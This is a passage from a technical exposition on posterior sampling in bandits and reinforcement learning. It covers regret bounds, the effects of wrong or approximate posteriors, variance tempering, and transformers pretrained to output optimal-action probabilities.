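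Goo and Hong deal with this by inserting the observed transition frequencies p̂ between the two models. Let V be the true model's optimal values. Then

(P_k − P) · V_k = (P_k − p̂) · V_k + (p̂ − P) · V + (p̂ − P) · (V_k − V),

where each product is a sum over next states. In the example above, suppose the agent has observed the good state 70% of the time and its true value is 4. The error of 1 then splits into 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, 0.1 · 4 = 0.4 and 0.1 · 1 = 0.1.

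The term (p̂ − P) · V compares the true model with the data, using the true model's values. Those values are fixed once the true model is fixed, so the tighter bound holds with high probability. Whether a model satisfies this bound depends only on the model and the history. The drawn model therefore satisfies it with the same probability as the true one, which bounds (P_k − p̂) · V_k.

Bounding the mismatch term, (p̂ − P) · (V_k − V), still introduces the extra √S, but the term is small when the two models assign similar values. Goo and Hong show that the variance of V_k − V, summed over an episode, is at most 2H times the sum of the one-step errors and the regret. The total regret x therefore satisfies a bound of the form x ≤ a + √(bx), which implies x ≤ 2a + b. The extra factor of S appears only in b, which grows logarithmically with the number of episodes.

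Without constants and logarithms, the final bound is √(SAH³K) + S²AH². With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the second term is larger for the first 80,000 episodes, so the theorem establishes the long-run rate but is weak early on. The older bounds have explicit constants, so we can calculate how loose they are. In the same example, the 2013 bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 5 million episodes, and the 2017 bound does so for nearly the first 2 million.

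### How often the optimal policy visits a state

The left-right example shows why the probability that an action is optimal in a state is not enough to guide exploration. After one move left and one move right, each action has probability 1/2 of being optimal in the current state, but no optimal policy would have reached that state. Tarbouriech and colleagues account for this with the posterior probability q_h(s,a) that the optimal policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. In the example, q is 1/2 for going left after only left moves and zero for any action after moves in both directions.

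Dividing by the total over actions turns q into a policy:

π_h(s,a) = q_h(s,a) / Σ_a′ q_h(s,a′).

This is the probability that a is optimal in s, given that the optimal policy reaches s. In the chain example, the agent leaves the first state with probability 1/2, and if it leaves, it continues to the end.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities and only the rewards are uncertain, PSRL visits each state-action pair with probability q_h(s,a). The policy built from q has the same visit probabilities, but not always the same distribution over whole episodes. Suppose an episode has two steps and the second state is the same whatever the first move was. There are two equally likely models, one with a reward of 1 for each move left and the other with a reward of 1 for each move right. PSRL makes both moves in the same direction, so its total reward is 2 or 0. The policy built from q chooses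 each move by a separate coin flip, so its total reward is 1 half the time. Both average 1. To reproduce PSRL exactly, the agent would have to condition its second move on its first, which it can't infer from the second state.

When the transitions are unknown, PSRL's actual visits need not match q. Suppose one of two doors leads to a treasure, and the agent considers each door equally likely to be the right one. The optimal policy reaches the treasure with probability 1, but PSRL reaches it in the first episode with probability 1/2. The match holds for visits inside the drawn model, where the chosen door always leads to the treasure.

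Averaging many PSRL draws estimates q, but calculating it exactly is usually intractable. Tarbouriech and colleagues propose an approximation called VAPOR. The expected optimal value is the sum, over steps, states and actions, of q times the expected reward given that the optimal policy makes that visit. Learning that an event of probability q has occurred can raise an expected reward by at most σ√(−2 log q), where σ measures the uncertainty about the mean reward. For q = 1/2 this limit is 1.18σ, while the largest possible increase for a Gaussian is 0.80σ. With known transitions, VAPOR looks for the visit probabilities λ, among those that some policy can produce, that maximise

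Σ λ · ( expected reward + σ√(−2 log λ) ).

This is a concave problem that standard methods can solve. Its solution favours uncertain rewards more than exact matching does. In the chain example, VAPOR goes to the end in the first episode, while PSRL takes two episodes on average. VAPOR also learned faster than PSRL in simulations of DeepSea, a grid where the agent must move right at every step to find the reward and receives a small penalty for each move right. Under independent Dirichlet priors on the transitions and independent priors on the rewards, VAPOR's regret bound matches the 2017 bound for PSRL.

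### "Optimality" in RL as inference

A popular approach known as "RL as inference" also assigns actions a probability of being optimal, but this is not a posterior probability in the sense used here. It gives every state-action pair a yes-or-no variable for optimality and makes the probability of "yes" proportional to the exponential of the reward. For a single choice, this leads to Boltzmann choice, the softmax rule from the psychological models:

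P(a) ∝ exp(β · expected reward of a),

where a larger β concentrates the choices on actions with high expected rewards.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that these probabilities leave out the agent's uncertainty. In their example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and every other action gives slightly less than 1. The agent is uncertain only about action 2, whose reward is fixed, so one try reveals it. Actions 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2 of being optimal, and the others have probability 0.

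With 100 actions, and a reward of 0.99 for each of the other 98, the choice probabilities are:

| Rule | Chance of trying action 2 before its reward is known | Chance of taking action 2 after learning that it pays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior sampling | 1/2 | 1 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 1 | 1/267 | 0.03 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 5 | 1/14,000 | 0.61 |

Action 2 has an expected reward of 0, the lowest of all, so raising β makes the agent even less likely to try it for the first time. Lowering β towards zero raises that chance to at most 1/100, but the agent then chooses almost at random even after it knows the answer. With β = 1, the agent spends about 99% of its early rounds on actions that cannot be optimal. Posterior sampling has an average total loss of 2.

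The problem gets worse over several steps. In the chain example, soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on this approach, takes each action with probability about 1/2 at every state and needs a number of episodes that grows like 2^L. The exponential formula gives the wrong individual probabilities, but even correct ones would not be enough if the agent drew from them separately at each state. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe PSRL as a single draw from the joint posterior of all the optimality variables.

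O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has produced useful algorithms for problems where exploration is not the main difficulty. They recommend a modified version called K-learning, which keeps the exponential form but raises the estimated value of uncertain actions. Tarbouriech and colleagues show that K-learning is close to a restricted version of VAPOR in which a single parameter sets the balance between optimism and randomness for every state and action. K-learning has the same regret bound as VAPOR but learned more slowly in the DeepSea simulations.

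## What fails when the posterior is wrong or only approximate?

The Bayesian guarantees in the previous sections assume that the agent samples from the correct posterior. If it samples from some other distribution, sampling a model and acting greedily still matches the probability of optimality under that distribution. But the chosen action no longer has the distribution of the true optimal action, so a step in the proofs fails.

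In the decomposition based on confidence bounds, for example, that step replaces E[U_t(A*) | H_t] with E[U_t(A_t) | H_t]. Let q_t(a) be the probability with which the agent actually takes action a. The expected regret in the round now has an extra term,

Σ_a ( α_t(a) − q_t(a) ) · U_t(a).

If U_t lies between 0 and 1, this term is at most the total variation distance between α_t and q_t, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. In the four-model example, an agent that weights the models equally takes the actions with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 instead of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.15. The old regret bound still holds if we add the sum of these distances over all rounds. Distances that shrink like 1/√t add at most 2√T, while a distance that stays at 0.01 can add 0.01 in every round.

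### A wrong prior

Suppose nature draws θ from a prior p, but the agent starts from a different prior q and updates it correctly. Russo and Van Roy bound the cost of this mistake. Let R(θ) be the agent's regret over T rounds when the true parameter is θ. This number depends on the agent's rule and on θ, but not on how nature chose θ. If p(θ)/q(θ) never exceeds C, then

∫ R(θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫ R(θ) · [p(θ)/q(θ)] · q(θ) dθ ≤ C · ∫ R(θ) q(θ) dθ.

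The integral on the right is what the agent's Bayesian regret would be if q were the correct prior. Matching would then hold, so all the earlier bounds apply to this integral. The agent's real Bayesian regret is at most C times as large.

For example, a doctor compares a standard treatment, whose success rate is known, with a new one. The doctor assumes that the new treatment's success rate x is uniform between 0 and 1, but new treatments usually disappoint, and the true density is 3(1 − x)². The ratio of the true density to the assumed one is highest at x = 0, where it is 3. Over 10,000 patients, the entropy bound for two actions limits the loss to 83 recoveries under the uniform prior, and therefore to 250 under the true one. The actual increase is probably much smaller, because the ratio is near 3 only when the new treatment almost always fails, which the doctor soon notices.

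In the reverse mistake, the doctor assumes the prior density 3(1 − x)² when the true prior is uniform. The ratio is then 1/(3(1 − x)²), which grows without limit as x approaches 1, so the bound is infinite. The harm is still modest, because the assumed prior is Beta(1,3), which is what a doctor with a uniform prior would believe after seeing two failures, and results from real patients soon outweigh two imaginary ones.

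The bound is also useless when there are many independent arms, because the ratios multiply. With ten new treatments and a ratio of up to 3 for each, C is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. An infinite ratio sometimes reflects a real failure. Suppose the standard treatment succeeds half the time and the doctor's prior rules out anything better. Posterior sampling then never tries the new treatment, and if the new treatment is better, regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.

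The argument covers only errors in the prior. If the rewards don't follow the assumed model, the right-hand side no longer describes a world in which the agent's beliefs are correct.

### A small error in every round

A wrong prior is a single mistake at the start, and data usually correct it. An agent that samples from an approximation because it can't compute its posterior can make a new mistake in every round. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows that regret can fail to stay under control even if the error is always below some small constant.

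Let p be the exact posterior and q the approximation. α-divergences measure the error in q, and they include the Kullback-Leibler divergences D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p). Here α selects a member of the family and is unrelated to the optimal-action probabilities α_t. D(p ‖ q) is large if q gives almost no probability to models that are plausible under p. D(q ‖ p) is large if q favours models that are very unlikely under p. Posterior sampling can still fail seriously when either divergence is small.

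Suppose two treatments have success rates of 0.9 and 0.6. To build a bad approximation with a small D(p ‖ q), Phan and colleagues divide the posterior density by a constant r > 1 in models where the better treatment has the higher success rate, and move the freed probability to models where the worse one does. The divergence is at most log r, yet the agent gives the worse treatment with probability at least 1 − 1/r in every round. With a permitted divergence of 0.01, about 1% of patients get the worse treatment, however much data the agent has. That means about 30 fewer recoveries per 10,000 patients.

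To keep D(q ‖ p) small, they remove every model in which the better arm is ahead and rescale the rest. The agent then never takes the better arm. The divergence is −log z, where z is the posterior probability that the worse arm is better, so it is only about 0.01 when z = 0.99. More data may not help. In the earlier example of a known action that succeeds half the time and an unknown action that succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4, suppose there is only a 1% chance that the probability is 3/4. An agent that drops this 1% always takes the known action, so it learns nothing about the unknown one and z stays at 0.99. Its Bayesian regret is 0.0025 per round. Exact posterior sampling would try the unknown action about once in 100 rounds and eventually learn whether it is better.

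These are worst cases, and a constant divergence need not cause linear regret. In a simulated two-armed problem, Phan and colleagues multiplied the posterior variance by 4.5², which keeps D(p ‖ q) at about 2 in every round. The draws still converge to the true means as data accumulate, but more slowly. Over 100 rounds, this agent had higher regret than exact posterior sampling. So did an agent that multiplied the variance by 0.3² and mostly stayed with the arm that its prior wrongly favoured.

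A common real approximation, mean-field variational inference, replaces a correlated posterior with independent distributions chosen to make D(q ‖ p) small. For Gaussians it keeps the means right but makes the variances too small. We can see the effect in the earlier example of two actions with posterior means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 1, where a correlation of ±0.9 shrinks each variance to 0.19:

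| Correlation | Exact probability that action 1 is better | Separate draws from the exact marginals | Mean-field approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

With a negative correlation, the approximation halves the exploration of action 2, from 40% of rounds to 21%.

### Repairs for approximate sampling

Forced exploration fixes the approximations that explore too little. In the version that Phan and colleagues analyse, the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability such as 1/t, which goes to zero but adds up to infinity over time. Every arm then gets unlimited data, so the exact posterior concentrates on the best arm. If D(q ‖ p) stays below ε, the approximation also concentrates on that arm, because it can give an arm with posterior probability z of being best a probability of at most (ε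 + log 2)/log(1/z), which goes to zero with z.

This works for any constant ε, but slowly. With ε = 1 and a posterior probability of one in a billion, the limit is still 8%. The theorem therefore proves only that average regret per round goes to zero, not how fast. Forced exploration can't fix the construction with a small D(p ‖ q), because that agent keeps giving the worse treatment even when the posterior is nearly certain.

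Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, exclude both failures by bounding two divergences at once, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0. The choices α = 2 and α = −1 show why this helps. If both divergences are at most ε, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives, for every set of models E,

p(E)² / (1 + 2ε) ≤ q(E) ≤ √( (1 + 2ε) · p(E) ).

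The lower limit stops the approximation from discarding models that have substantial posterior probability. The upper limit makes q(E) go to zero whenever p(E) does, so an arm can't still be chosen 1% of the time once its posterior probability of being optimal has gone to zero.

Huang and colleagues prove that under such a condition, posterior sampling for linear models keeps its usual regret rate for a fixed parameter, for any finite ε, but with larger constants. With ε = 1, an event that has probability 0.16 under the exact distribution might have only 0.008 under the approximation, and some terms of their bound grow by a factor of about 19. The condition is also hard to check in practice, because it compares the approximation with the posterior that the agent couldn't sample from.

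Other researchers use samplers whose error shrinks as data accumulate. Huang and colleagues describe several that use Langevin algorithms, which take many small, noisy steps towards more probable models to produce an approximate posterior sample. These samplers restore the usual rates, but variational methods can have a systematic bias that never shrinks. Neural networks trained to imitate posterior draws are also approximate samplers.

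### When the true parameter is fixed

A doctor might want a guarantee that holds for the actual success rates of two treatments, not just on average over a prior. Once θ is fixed, the optimal action is not random, so probability matching gives no such guarantee directly. The density ratio doesn't help either, because a "true prior" concentrated on a single θ has an infinite ratio to any continuous prior. With a finite list of models, the ratio is 1 divided by the prior probability of the true model, which is finite but can be large. For a thousand equally likely models, it is 1,000.

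Symmetry can make a Bayesian regret bound hold for every θ. Russo and Van Roy consider a linear model whose weight vector has a known length and is equally likely to point in any direction, with actions that fill a ball. Posterior sampling then has the same regret for every θ, so a bound on the average applies to each one, but most problems lack this symmetry.

Kaufmann and colleagues needed a different argument for Bernoulli arms. They count how often the agent takes each worse arm. A confidence-bound algorithm takes a worse arm only if the bound for the best arm has dropped below the best arm's true mean, which is rare, or if the worse arm's bound is still above that mean, which stops happening after enough tries. This reasoning fails for posterior sampling, because a draw from the best arm's posterior falls below the true mean about half the time, even when the posterior is narrow and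 well centred.

They therefore compare the draws with a lower threshold, μ₁ − √(6 log t / N), where μ₁ is the best arm's mean and N is the number of times the agent has tried it. Once N is reasonably large, the best arm's draw rarely falls below this threshold, so a worse arm is usually chosen only if its own draw exceeds it. As N grows, the threshold rises towards μ₁, and the worse arm's draws stop reaching it.

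This leaves the hard part, which is to show that the agent keeps trying the best arm even after bad luck. Take the success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 again, with uniform priors, and suppose the better treatment fails on its first m patients. Its posterior is Beta(1, m + 1), so its draw exceeds 0.75 with probability (1/4)^(m+1). Meanwhile the agent gives the other treatment, whose posterior narrows around 0.6 until its draws almost never exceed 0.75. From then on, the better treatment waits at most about 4^(m+1) rounds on average for its next patient. Each further failure makes the wait four times as long, but a failure has a probability of only 0.1. Weighted by the chance of getting there, the waits add up to

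4 · (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) ≈ 6.7 rounds.

The sum is finite because the better treatment only has to beat a level below its own success rate.

Kaufmann and colleagues prove more generally that, for some b between 0 and 1, the probabilities that the agent has tried the best arm at most t^b times by round t have a finite sum over all t. An agent that tried the best arm so rarely would have to go a long stretch without trying it. During that stretch, the other arms' posteriors narrow while the best arm's doesn't change. The best arm's chance of a high enough draw therefore doesn't shrink, so the agent is very unlikely to go that long without choosing it.

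Write Δ_a for the gap between the best mean μ* and arm a's mean μ_a. For every ε > 0, they obtain

regret ≤ (1 + ε) · Σ_a Δ_a · (log T + log log T) / D(μ_a ‖ μ*) + C,

where D compares the success-or-failure distributions with those means, and C depends on ε and the success rates but not on T. The leading term matches the Lai-Robbins lower bound. For success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.311 and the leading term is about 0.96 · log T, or 9 lost recoveries after 10,000 patients and 13 after a million. C can be large, so this describes the long run and does not give a usable figure for a short trial. The uniform prior is part of the algorithm here, and nobody has to believe that nature drew the success rates from it.

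### Variance inflation and tempering

In a linear model with d unknown weights, the analogous requirement is that the best action's sampled reward is at least as high as its true reward in a constant share of rounds. Worst-case proofs must allow for an estimate of that reward that is too low by about √d posterior standard deviations, but a draw typically moves the estimate by only one standard deviation. The chance that a draw makes up the shortfall is about 0.16 for one weight, 0.0008 for ten and 10⁻¹² for fifty.

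Earlier proofs dealt with this by inflating the variance of the sampling distribution by a factor of about d, which brings the chance back to 0.16. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret this factor, which had looked like a device to make the proof work, as the effect of tempering the posterior. Their agent raises the likelihood of the data to a power w between 0 and 1. With w = 1/10, ten recoveries count as one, and once there are plenty of data the variance is about ten times what it would be without tempering.

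An agent that samples from a tempered posterior still satisfies the equivalence. As Jaiswal and colleagues note, it takes each action with the probability that the action is optimal under the tempered posterior. Tempering deliberately makes these probabilities differ from those under the ordinary posterior so that the agent explores more.

With w = 1/d, the proof gives expected regret of order d^1.5 · √T · log T for a fixed parameter. Earlier proofs relied on an explicit Gaussian sampling distribution. This one allows other priors and reward models, including yes-or-no outcomes, provided the prior density is continuous, positive and bounded with thin tails, and the likelihood is smooth enough for the posterior to become nearly Gaussian. If w stays fixed as d grows, the bound grows exponentially with d.

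The best possible regret rate is d√T, and Jaiswal and colleagues show that tempering with w = 1/d can't reach it. In their example, each action consists of d settings between −1 and 1, and every weight is either +μ or −μ, with μ proportional to √(d/T), so the agent has to get the sign of each weight right. When w = 1/d, the draws are so spread out that each sign still has at least a constant probability of being wrong, which gives regret of order d^1.5 · √T. The lower bound contains a factor no larger than Φ(−c√(wd)), where c sets the size of the weights. For c = 1, this limit is 0.16 at w = 1/d but 0.0008 for ten weights at w = 1, so we can conclude very little about ordinary posterior sampling from the example.

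The earlier Bayesian bound for linear models holds without inflating the posterior, so the extra √d comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every parameter value. Huang and colleagues avoid this factor by taking the action whose reward has the highest posterior quantile. Their regret bound is d√T, up to logarithmic factors, for Gaussian sampling distributions.

### Bad luck under a correct prior

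Bayesian optimisation searches for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, often by modelling it as a draw from a Gaussian process. Takeno and Iwazaki assume that this prior is correct and that the agent can sample whole functions exactly from the posterior. Posterior sampling therefore matches the probability of optimality, but it still does badly at some parameters in their two-armed example, where regret reaches T/2 with a small probability.

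The two mean rewards have prior means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 1/2. Suppose the first is 8.6 and the second is at least 9.6. After the agent has measured the first arm accurately, it expects only 4.3 from the second, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The second arm's draw would have to be almost five standard deviations above its mean to win, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 million, so the agent will almost certainly stay with the first arm for 100 rounds. Rewards this high are so improbable under the prior that they hardly affect the average.

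Takeno and Iwazaki also count the rounds in which the agent falls short of the maximum by at least a tolerance Δ. For very smooth functions, the expected number of these rounds grows only like a power of log T. Matching can fail when restricted to these rounds, because whether a round is counted depends on the true function. Takeno and Iwazaki therefore bound the uncertainty at the chosen point and at the true maximum separately.

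From this they derive a regret bound of order √T · log T for very smooth functions, and of order √T up to logarithms for some rougher ones. Both bounds hold with any chosen probability below 1, but their constants depend on the shape of the function, such as how much higher its highest peak is than the next. They conjecture that inflating the variance would make very bad runs much rarer.

### How often the agent takes each arm

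Regret bounds limit the number of tries on worse arms but don't show how those tries are distributed. Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling: Precise Arm-Pull Dynamics and Adaptive Inference*, works this out for fixed mean rewards when the agent uses Gaussian posteriors and knows the noise variance σ², though the noise need not be Gaussian. For a worse arm with gap Δ, the number of tries divided by 2σ² · log T / Δ² converges to 1 in probability. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.5 and 20,000 rounds, the formula gives about 79 tries.

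This is the Lai-Robbins rate, and it holds in typical runs as well as on average. If the agent draws from a distribution with thinner tails instead of a Gaussian, it can try the worse arms arbitrarily rarely in typical runs, but the average number of tries is far higher.

If several arms tie for best, their shares of the rounds never settle down to fixed values. Han proves that the shares converge to a random limit that depends only on how many arms tie. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the instability with two equally good arms and a noise variance of 1. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of tries after t rounds, and let W₁ and W₂ be the errors of the two sample averages, measured in standard errors. Then

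P(next try goes to arm 1) = Φ( √(N₂/t) · W₁ − √(N₁/t) · W₂ ).

Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, but W₁ and W₂ don't. If both arms have been tried equally often, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0, the probability that arm 1 gets the next try is 0.76, whether t is 100 or a million.

Regret is unaffected because the arms are equally good, but statistical inference suffers. An arm with unlucky early results gets fewer tries, so its low average has less chance to recover. In Han's simulations with two tied arms, the middle 95% of the standardised errors runs from −2.57 to 1.90, rather than −1.96 to 1.96. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore covers the true mean only about 90% of the time. A corrected interval runs from 1.90 standard errors below the sample average to 2.57 above it. (Han's printed formula swaps these two numbers.) The correction requires knowing how many arms tie for best,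 which is often what the experiment is meant to find out.

Yan and Zhong change the sampling rule instead. They either multiply the variance of the draws by a factor that grows with T, however slowly, or keep the variance unchanged and add a bonus to arms that have been tried only a few times. A larger variance weakens the influence of W₁ and W₂. In the example above, a factor of 10 lowers the probability from 0.76 to 0.59. Yan and Zhong prove that, for any fixed number of arms and noise with thin tails, the tied arms then receive equal shares of the tries in the long run and the usual confidence intervals become valid.

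The theorem allows the factor to grow extremely slowly, but a short experiment needs a substantial one. Yan and Zhong simulated six arms, three of them tied for best, using a factor of (1 + log log T)², which is about 10 for 10,000 rounds. The intervals covered the true mean close to 95% of the time. Each worse arm then gets nearly eight times as many tries as under ordinary posterior sampling, according to their long-run formula.

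## Can a model learn the optimal-action probabilities directly?

Posterior sampling normally requires a posterior to sample from. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead train a neural network to output the optimal-action probabilities. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which uses the transformer design behind large language models, takes a history of actions and rewards and outputs a probability for each action.

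The network trains on many simulated problems, each with a record of some actions and their rewards. The optimal action is known because the problem is simulated, and the network learns to predict that action from the record. On a new problem, the network's weights stay fixed. The agent samples an action from the network's output, adds the action and its reward to the history, and runs the network again on the longer history.

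In the main bandit test, five actions had mean rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and individual rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3. Over 500 rounds on 200 new problems, the network's regret matched that of posterior sampling and of a confidence-bound algorithm, although it was not explicitly trained to explore.

### Why the ideal output is α_t

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives action a the probability m(a), its loss on one simulated problem is −log m(A*). Many simulated problems can produce the same history, and they don't all have the same optimal action. Action a is optimal in a share α_t(a) of them, so the average loss for that history is

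−Σ_a α_t(a) · log m(a) = H_t(A*) + D(α_t ‖ m).

The entropy H_t(A*) doesn't depend on the network, and the divergence is zero only when m equals α_t. So a network with the lowest possible loss outputs the optimal-action probabilities, and sampling from its output is posterior sampling by the action-level recipe.

Suppose we simulate 12,000 pairs of treatments with uniform success rates and give the first treatment to one patient in each. About 6,000 of these patients recover, and the first treatment is better in about 4,000 of those pairs. A network given this history therefore minimises its average log loss by assigning the first treatment a probability of 2/3. The loss is then 0.637 nats, compared with 0.693 for an output of 1/2 and 0.838 for an output of 0.9. If we instead scored the network on how often its top choice was right, it would do best by always naming the first treatment in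 this case, and it would not learn how often to try the second.

The agent never draws a model when it acts, because the draws happen during training. The simulated problems that share a history are draws from the posterior given that history, and each is labelled with its optimal action. The labels are therefore the actions that sampling a model and acting greedily would have chosen, and the network learns how often each one occurs.

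### Capacity, data and the choice of problems

The derivation assumes a perfectly trained network. When rewards are continuous, almost no history occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, show that for linear bandits, a sufficiently large transformer can approximate posterior sampling closely. They also bound the cost of training on only n simulated histories. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the network's expected total reward over T rounds differs from that of posterior sampling by at most a constant times

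T² · √R · ( √(log(N · T/δ)/n) + √ε ),

with probability 1 − δ. N measures how many different networks the training could produce, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the exact probabilities.

R measures how much the training histories differ from those that posterior sampling would produce. It equals 1 if posterior sampling chose the actions. If the actions were chosen uniformly at random from K options over T rounds, R can be as large as K^T, which is about 10¹⁴ for five actions and 20 rounds. Random histories still lead to the right answer with unlimited data, but this bound does not rule out needing an enormous amount.

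The simulated problems also have to follow the same distribution as the real ones, because the simulated distribution is the network's prior. If the two differ, the earlier density-ratio bound for a wrong prior applies.

The network can also learn structure that it isn't explicitly given. In one test by Lee and colleagues, the mean rewards of ten actions depended linearly on two unknown weights. An algorithm that did not use this structure generated the training histories. The trained network had much lower regret than that algorithm and nearly matched a confidence-bound method that was given the actions' features.

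### Histories with hidden information

A less obvious condition concerns whoever chose the actions in the training histories. Among the simulated problems that share a history, the share with parameter θ is proportional to

prior(θ) · Π_s P(A_s | θ, H_s) · Π_s P(R_s | θ, A_s).

If the choices depend only on earlier results and fresh randomness, P(A_s | θ, H_s) is the same for every θ and cancels. Lee and colleagues call such histories compliant. They prove that any two compliant ways of choosing actions lead to the same ideal network if both can produce the same histories.

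Suppose instead that the training histories come from doctors who know which of two treatments is better and give it 90% of the time. One patient gets the first treatment and does not recover. The doctor's choice favours the first treatment by 9 to 1, and the failure favours the second by 2 to 1, so an ideal network assigns a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82, to the first treatment being better. This is correct if a knowledgeable doctor chose the treatment, but if the agent chose it at random, the correct probability is 1/3.

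Hidden information can be useful when the network only analyses data that others collected. Lee and colleagues trained a second network on histories that favoured the optimal action, and it did very well on new datasets that contained expert choices. The problem arises when an agent uses such a network to collect its own data.

### Why an agent's own actions are not evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and simulates it with five arms. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25% of the time. The agent imitates an expert who chooses the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

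When a deluded agent takes arm 3, it multiplies its odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A reward then multiplies these odds by 3, and the absence of a reward divides them by 3. The odds at least double either way, so the agent tends to repeat its earlier choices. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, it settled on a wrong arm. When the agent did not treat its own choices as evidence, it took the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

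Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived the correct update from a general principle. They assume a designer has an expert policy for every possible environment but doesn't know which one the agent will face. The designer wants a single agent whose behaviour has the smallest expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from that of the right expert.

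If the calculation treats the agent's past actions as ordinary evidence, the solution is a mixture of experts whose weights change every time the agent acts. This mixture deludes itself. Ortega and Braun therefore treat the actions as causal interventions. The agent itself set their values, so they carry no information about the facts on which an expert would have based the choice. The weight of each θ is then proportional to

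prior(θ) · Π_s P(R_s | θ, A_s),

with no factor for the actions. The unique solution, called the Bayesian control rule, is to draw θ with these weights and act as the expert for that θ would. If every expert acts optimally, this is posterior sampling. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes* (2010) describes the rule's way of selecting actions as a probability matching method.

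DPT has the same objective. When the expert always takes the optimal action, the divergence in a single round is the negative log probability that the agent gives to that action, which is the cross-entropy loss.

Ortega and colleagues proposed a similar training scheme two years before DPT. The network samples an action, which is added to the history. An expert who knows θ then reveals the action they would have taken. The loss uses the expert's action, but the history does not include it. The scheme needs an expert who can respond to the network's choices, because recordings of experts don't show what would have happened after a different action.

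### Several steps in one episode

A bandit problem has one step per episode, so the equivalence with posterior sampling applies to DPT as Lee and colleagues ran it. For longer episodes, Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal network behaves exactly like PSRL, but only if it has an additional input. Besides the data D from earlier episodes, it needs a list ξ of the states and actions in the current episode so far. During training, ξ contains arbitrary states, each with the action that is optimal there in the simulated problem. The ideal network then weights each θ by

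P(θ | D, ξ) ∝ P(θ | D) · Π_i π*_θ(a_i | s_i),

where π*_θ(a_i | s_i) is 1 if the optimal policy for θ takes action a_i in state s_i, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's own actions now count as evidence, but only about which model the agent has in effect drawn for this episode, as in the step-by-step version of PSRL. When the episode ends, its actions and results join D, where the choice of actions does not count as evidence, and ξ resets to empty. This use of actions as evidence therefore does not contradict the Bayesian control rule.

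Lee and colleagues left this input out of the DPT they ran on such problems, which they call a convenient approximation. Even with perfect training, that DPT would sample each move separately, so it could fail in the left-right example just like the agent that redraws at every step. It still did well in their tests. In one, an agent had 100 steps per episode to find a hidden goal in a 10-by-10 room. On new goals, DPT learned faster on average than a network trained to imitate another algorithm's learning process. An agent in such a room can undo a wrong move, so sampling moves separately does less harm there than in the left-right example.

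### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

The theory describes an ideal network, and Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested real ones. Their definition of a posterior sampler is generous. It allows any prior and any fixed rule K for acting on a drawn parameter, as long as the probability of action a is

∫ K(a | θ) · P(θ | H_t) dθ.

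A network with the wrong prior could therefore still qualify. Chen and colleagues derive two conditions that every such sampler must satisfy.

The output may depend on the history only through its sufficient statistics, which determine the posterior. For success-or-failure rewards, these are the numbers of tries and successes for each action, so a success followed by a failure on the same action must lead to the same output as a failure followed by a success. For Gaussian rewards with a known variance, they are the number of tries and the total reward for each action, so rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 from one action must have the same effect as rewards of 0.1 and 0.9 from that action. For a linear model in which action a has features x_a, they are the sums over all rounds of x_a·x_aᵀ and of x_a times the reward.

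The action probabilities must also form a martingale, which means that their expected future value equals their current value. Kalkanlı and Özgür's convergence proof used this property of α_t, which holds provided that the future data follow the agent's own predictions. For the two treatments with posteriors Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,1), the next round has four possible outcomes:

| Treatment and result | Probability under posterior sampling | New probability that the first is better |
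| --- | --- | --- |
| First, success | 4/9 | 3/4 |
| First, failure | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| Second, success | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Second, failure | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The weighted average of the new probabilities is 2/3, the same as the current one.

Thall and Wathen's rule for clinical trials with c = 1/2 satisfies the condition on sufficient statistics but not the martingale condition, because it gives the first treatment with probability 0.586 now and with an average probability of 0.592 one patient later. But choosing treatments by a fair coin satisfies both conditions, so satisfying them would not prove that a network does posterior sampling.

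### Testing trained networks

Chen and colleagues trained small networks on bandits with five actions (Gaussian and Bernoulli) or ten (linear). To test the first condition, they drew 5,000 new problems with histories and altered each history without changing its sufficient statistics. One alteration sorted the rounds by reward, from lowest to highest. The other replaced each action's rewards with their average plus random noise that summed to zero. They used only sorting for Bernoulli bandits because those rewards must be 0 or 1. They then used a paired Hotelling test, which extends the paired t-test to several variables, to check whether the action probabilities had changed on average.

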